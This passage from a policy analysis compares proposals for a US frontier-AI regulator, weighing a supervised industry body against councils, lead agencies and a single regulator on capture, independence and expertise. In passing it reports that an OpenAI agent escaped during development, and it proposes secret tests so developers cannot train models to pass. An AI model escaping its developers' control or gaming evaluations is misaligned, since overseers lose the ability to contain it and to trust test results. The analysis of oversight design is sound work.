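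### The proposals from DeepMind and the Treasury

Thomas first suggested a FINRA for AI in April 2026, and Google adopted the structure in a policy paper in June. The idea became prominent on July 14, when Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Industry would provide most of the body's funding, and the federal government would oversee it. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

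Under his plan, a model would count as "Frontier-class" if it reached certain scores on the body's own benchmarks. Developers would at first volunteer such models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the United States, even if it came from another country. The body would replace outdated tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write secret ones so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

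Much of the industry liked the plan. Fortune (2026) listed Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the plan's supporters, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. The plan's main gap is that its tests come just before release, too late to catch an agent that escapes during development, as OpenAI's did. Hassabis would encourage developers to keep strong internal security but not require it.

Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Bessent chairs FSOC, the country's best-known financial council, yet the plan did not call for a council. It was meant to satisfy both banks worried about cyberattacks and developers angry about the June export controls, according to Eastland and Cook. It left open how the regulator would raise money, what it would test and how far the SEC would be involved.

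Neither plan had produced a regulator by early December. In July, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had Bessent's plan, and Trump had not yet reviewed it. Hassabis had hoped his standards body would be operating before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The September accord also relies on outside evaluators whom the companies pay, but it sets no common test that a model must pass.

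### Thomas's design

Thomas supplies most of the detail that the other two plans lack.

Any company that maintains a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join the industry body. The supervising agency would update this threshold, because established companies would otherwise set it to suit themselves. The agency could also add a company that had structured itself to avoid joining. Foreign developers would have to follow the body's rules for the American market but could not vote on them.

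The board would have two or three more independent governors than industry governors. The member companies would elect the industry governors, so no company would own a seat. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

Thomas would let the supervisor ask the industry body for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline set in law. If the body missed the deadline or proposed an inadequate rule, the supervisor could impose its own. This combines two existing models. The federal energy regulator can order the grid's reliability organization to propose a standard but can't impose consequences for a poor one, while the SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules. Thomas would limit the supervisor to the subjects listed in the statute and let courts settle disputes.

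The body's examiners would audit developers from the selection of training data to monitoring after release. Models for internal use would also have to pass safety tests. Most disputes would end in an agreed fix. The body would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, while the supervisor would keep the power to suspend a model or levy a large fine.

The deadline rule is the best part of this design, because an industry body that stalled would lose the right to draft its own rule. But the deadline works only if the supervisor is willing to enforce it. A president who opposed regulation could appoint a supervisor who never asked for a rule, and the industry body could then write one mild set of rules and stop.

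Thomas would build the supervisor from the parts of CAISI that test models and coordinate with other agencies. He thinks the SEC lacks the technical skill and security clearances to judge biological or cyber threats. He dismisses councils in one sentence, saying multiagency committees such as FSOC "have proved cumbersome". FSOC's long review of MetLife supports him. But FSOC was also slow because its chairs didn't want to use its powers, and a different structure would not have changed their minds.

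Making membership compulsory would take an act of Congress. Thomas suggests that in the meantime the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary version. This would protect the companies from antitrust suits when they discuss safety with each other. The government could then buy AI only from developers that met the body's standards.

### Who would control the industry body?

The obvious objection to a supervised industry body is that companies would write their own rules. A coalition of campaign groups told Senate leaders in September that government, "not AI companies", must set binding standards (ARI 2026). In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen and two colleagues compare industry funding with the fees that credit-rating agencies took from the companies whose securities they rated, before the agencies lost public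 trust in 2008. Nguyen and his colleagues would let companies pay for shared testing tools but keep industry money away from the people who define what "safe" means.

Thomas would fund the industry body with money from companies that sell computing power, so that no single developer could threaten to withhold it. But some of the largest sellers, including Google, are also developers. He also expects rival members to want each other examined. That is plausible for a body like FINRA, which has thousands of members, but half a dozen companies may find it easier to be lenient with one another.

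Thomas's method for choosing independent governors is a weak point. A candidate would need majority support from the independent governors and, separately, from the industry governors. On a board with ten industry governors, five could keep out any critic. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, but the industry could use this veto to choose its own overseers. Consulting the industry governors without giving them a vote would be safer.

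The board's independence from the president is also less secure than it looks. Thomas argues that the president could not dismiss the board of a private nonprofit. But the president would control the supervisor, which would approve every rule and the budget and could veto new governors. A court might also decide that the board is part of the government. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down some of the job protections for members of the accounting oversight board, a nonprofit corporation that the SEC supervises. The SEC appointed those members, while Thomas's board would mostly choose its own, and that difference could decide the case.

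Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary regulator industry funding, high pay and faster procedures. He doubts that it would, because it has combined all three only in self-regulatory organizations. Congress has gone partway, though, by giving financial regulators pay exemptions.

### The designs compared

| | Stronger council | Lead agency | Single regulator | Supervised industry body |
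|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow if a measure needs many votes | Fast where it already has the power | Fast, after a slow start | Fast at drafting, but each rule needs approval |
| Expertise | Borrowed from its members | Deep in one field | Depends on pay | Best, because it can match industry pay |
| Independence from the president | Weak | Weak | Weak | Partial, through its board |
| Breadth of view | Widest | Narrowest | Wide, if other agencies cooperate | Narrow on secret threats |
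| Risk of capture | Lowest, since no one industry deals with every member | Depends on the agency's mission | High, with so few companies to oversee | Highest |

A council's one clear advantage is breadth, which matters most when officials are still working out what the danger is and less when someone has to stop a release within days. An industry body has the advantages of better pay and technical knowledge, but it needs a regulator above it to secure public trust and the power to suspend a model. Thomas's design already includes that regulator. Congress would have to create the regulator first in any case, and could then decide whether an industry body should draft rules for it.

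### Other agencies' secrets

Whichever body takes charge will need information and expertise that only other agencies have. The NSA knows which software flaws foreign hackers are using. The national laboratories have scientists who can judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a weapon. Hassabis wants his proposed standards body to test models with them. The AI Kill Switch Act requires Homeland Security to consult two other officials before it acts. Even Thomas, who finds councils cumbersome, would make interagency coordination one of his proposed supervisor's two core tasks.

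Secrecy makes this harder for a private body. Nguyen and his colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has produced information that was a national security asset, while tests of frontier models soon will. A body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Dangerous abilities might go unexamined if it guarded its findings too closely, and it could end up working for the intelligence agencies if it relied on them for protection.

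A council can help a single regulator by advising it. If the regulator performed like the invented agencies described earlier, recognizing a dangerous model 60 percent of the time and blocking a harmless one 10 percent of the time, it would miss four dangerous models in ten. A second group of experts, equally accurate, could check every model the regulator cleared and require it to look again, but not overrule it. The regulator would then catch about 74 percent of dangerous models, while its false alarms would rise only from 10 percent to 11. These figures assume that each judgment is independent, including the regulator's second look, so the real gain would be smaller. But the downside would be small, and no agency would gain a veto.

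To get other agencies' advice, an AI regulator needs a stronger right to their data than FSOC has. Agencies should have to answer its requests by a set date or explain in writing why they refuse, and the regulator needs enough staff with security clearances to read the answers.

Congress also has a coordination problem. After the midterms, Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee to bring Congress's work on AI together, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, who is about to take over the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics.
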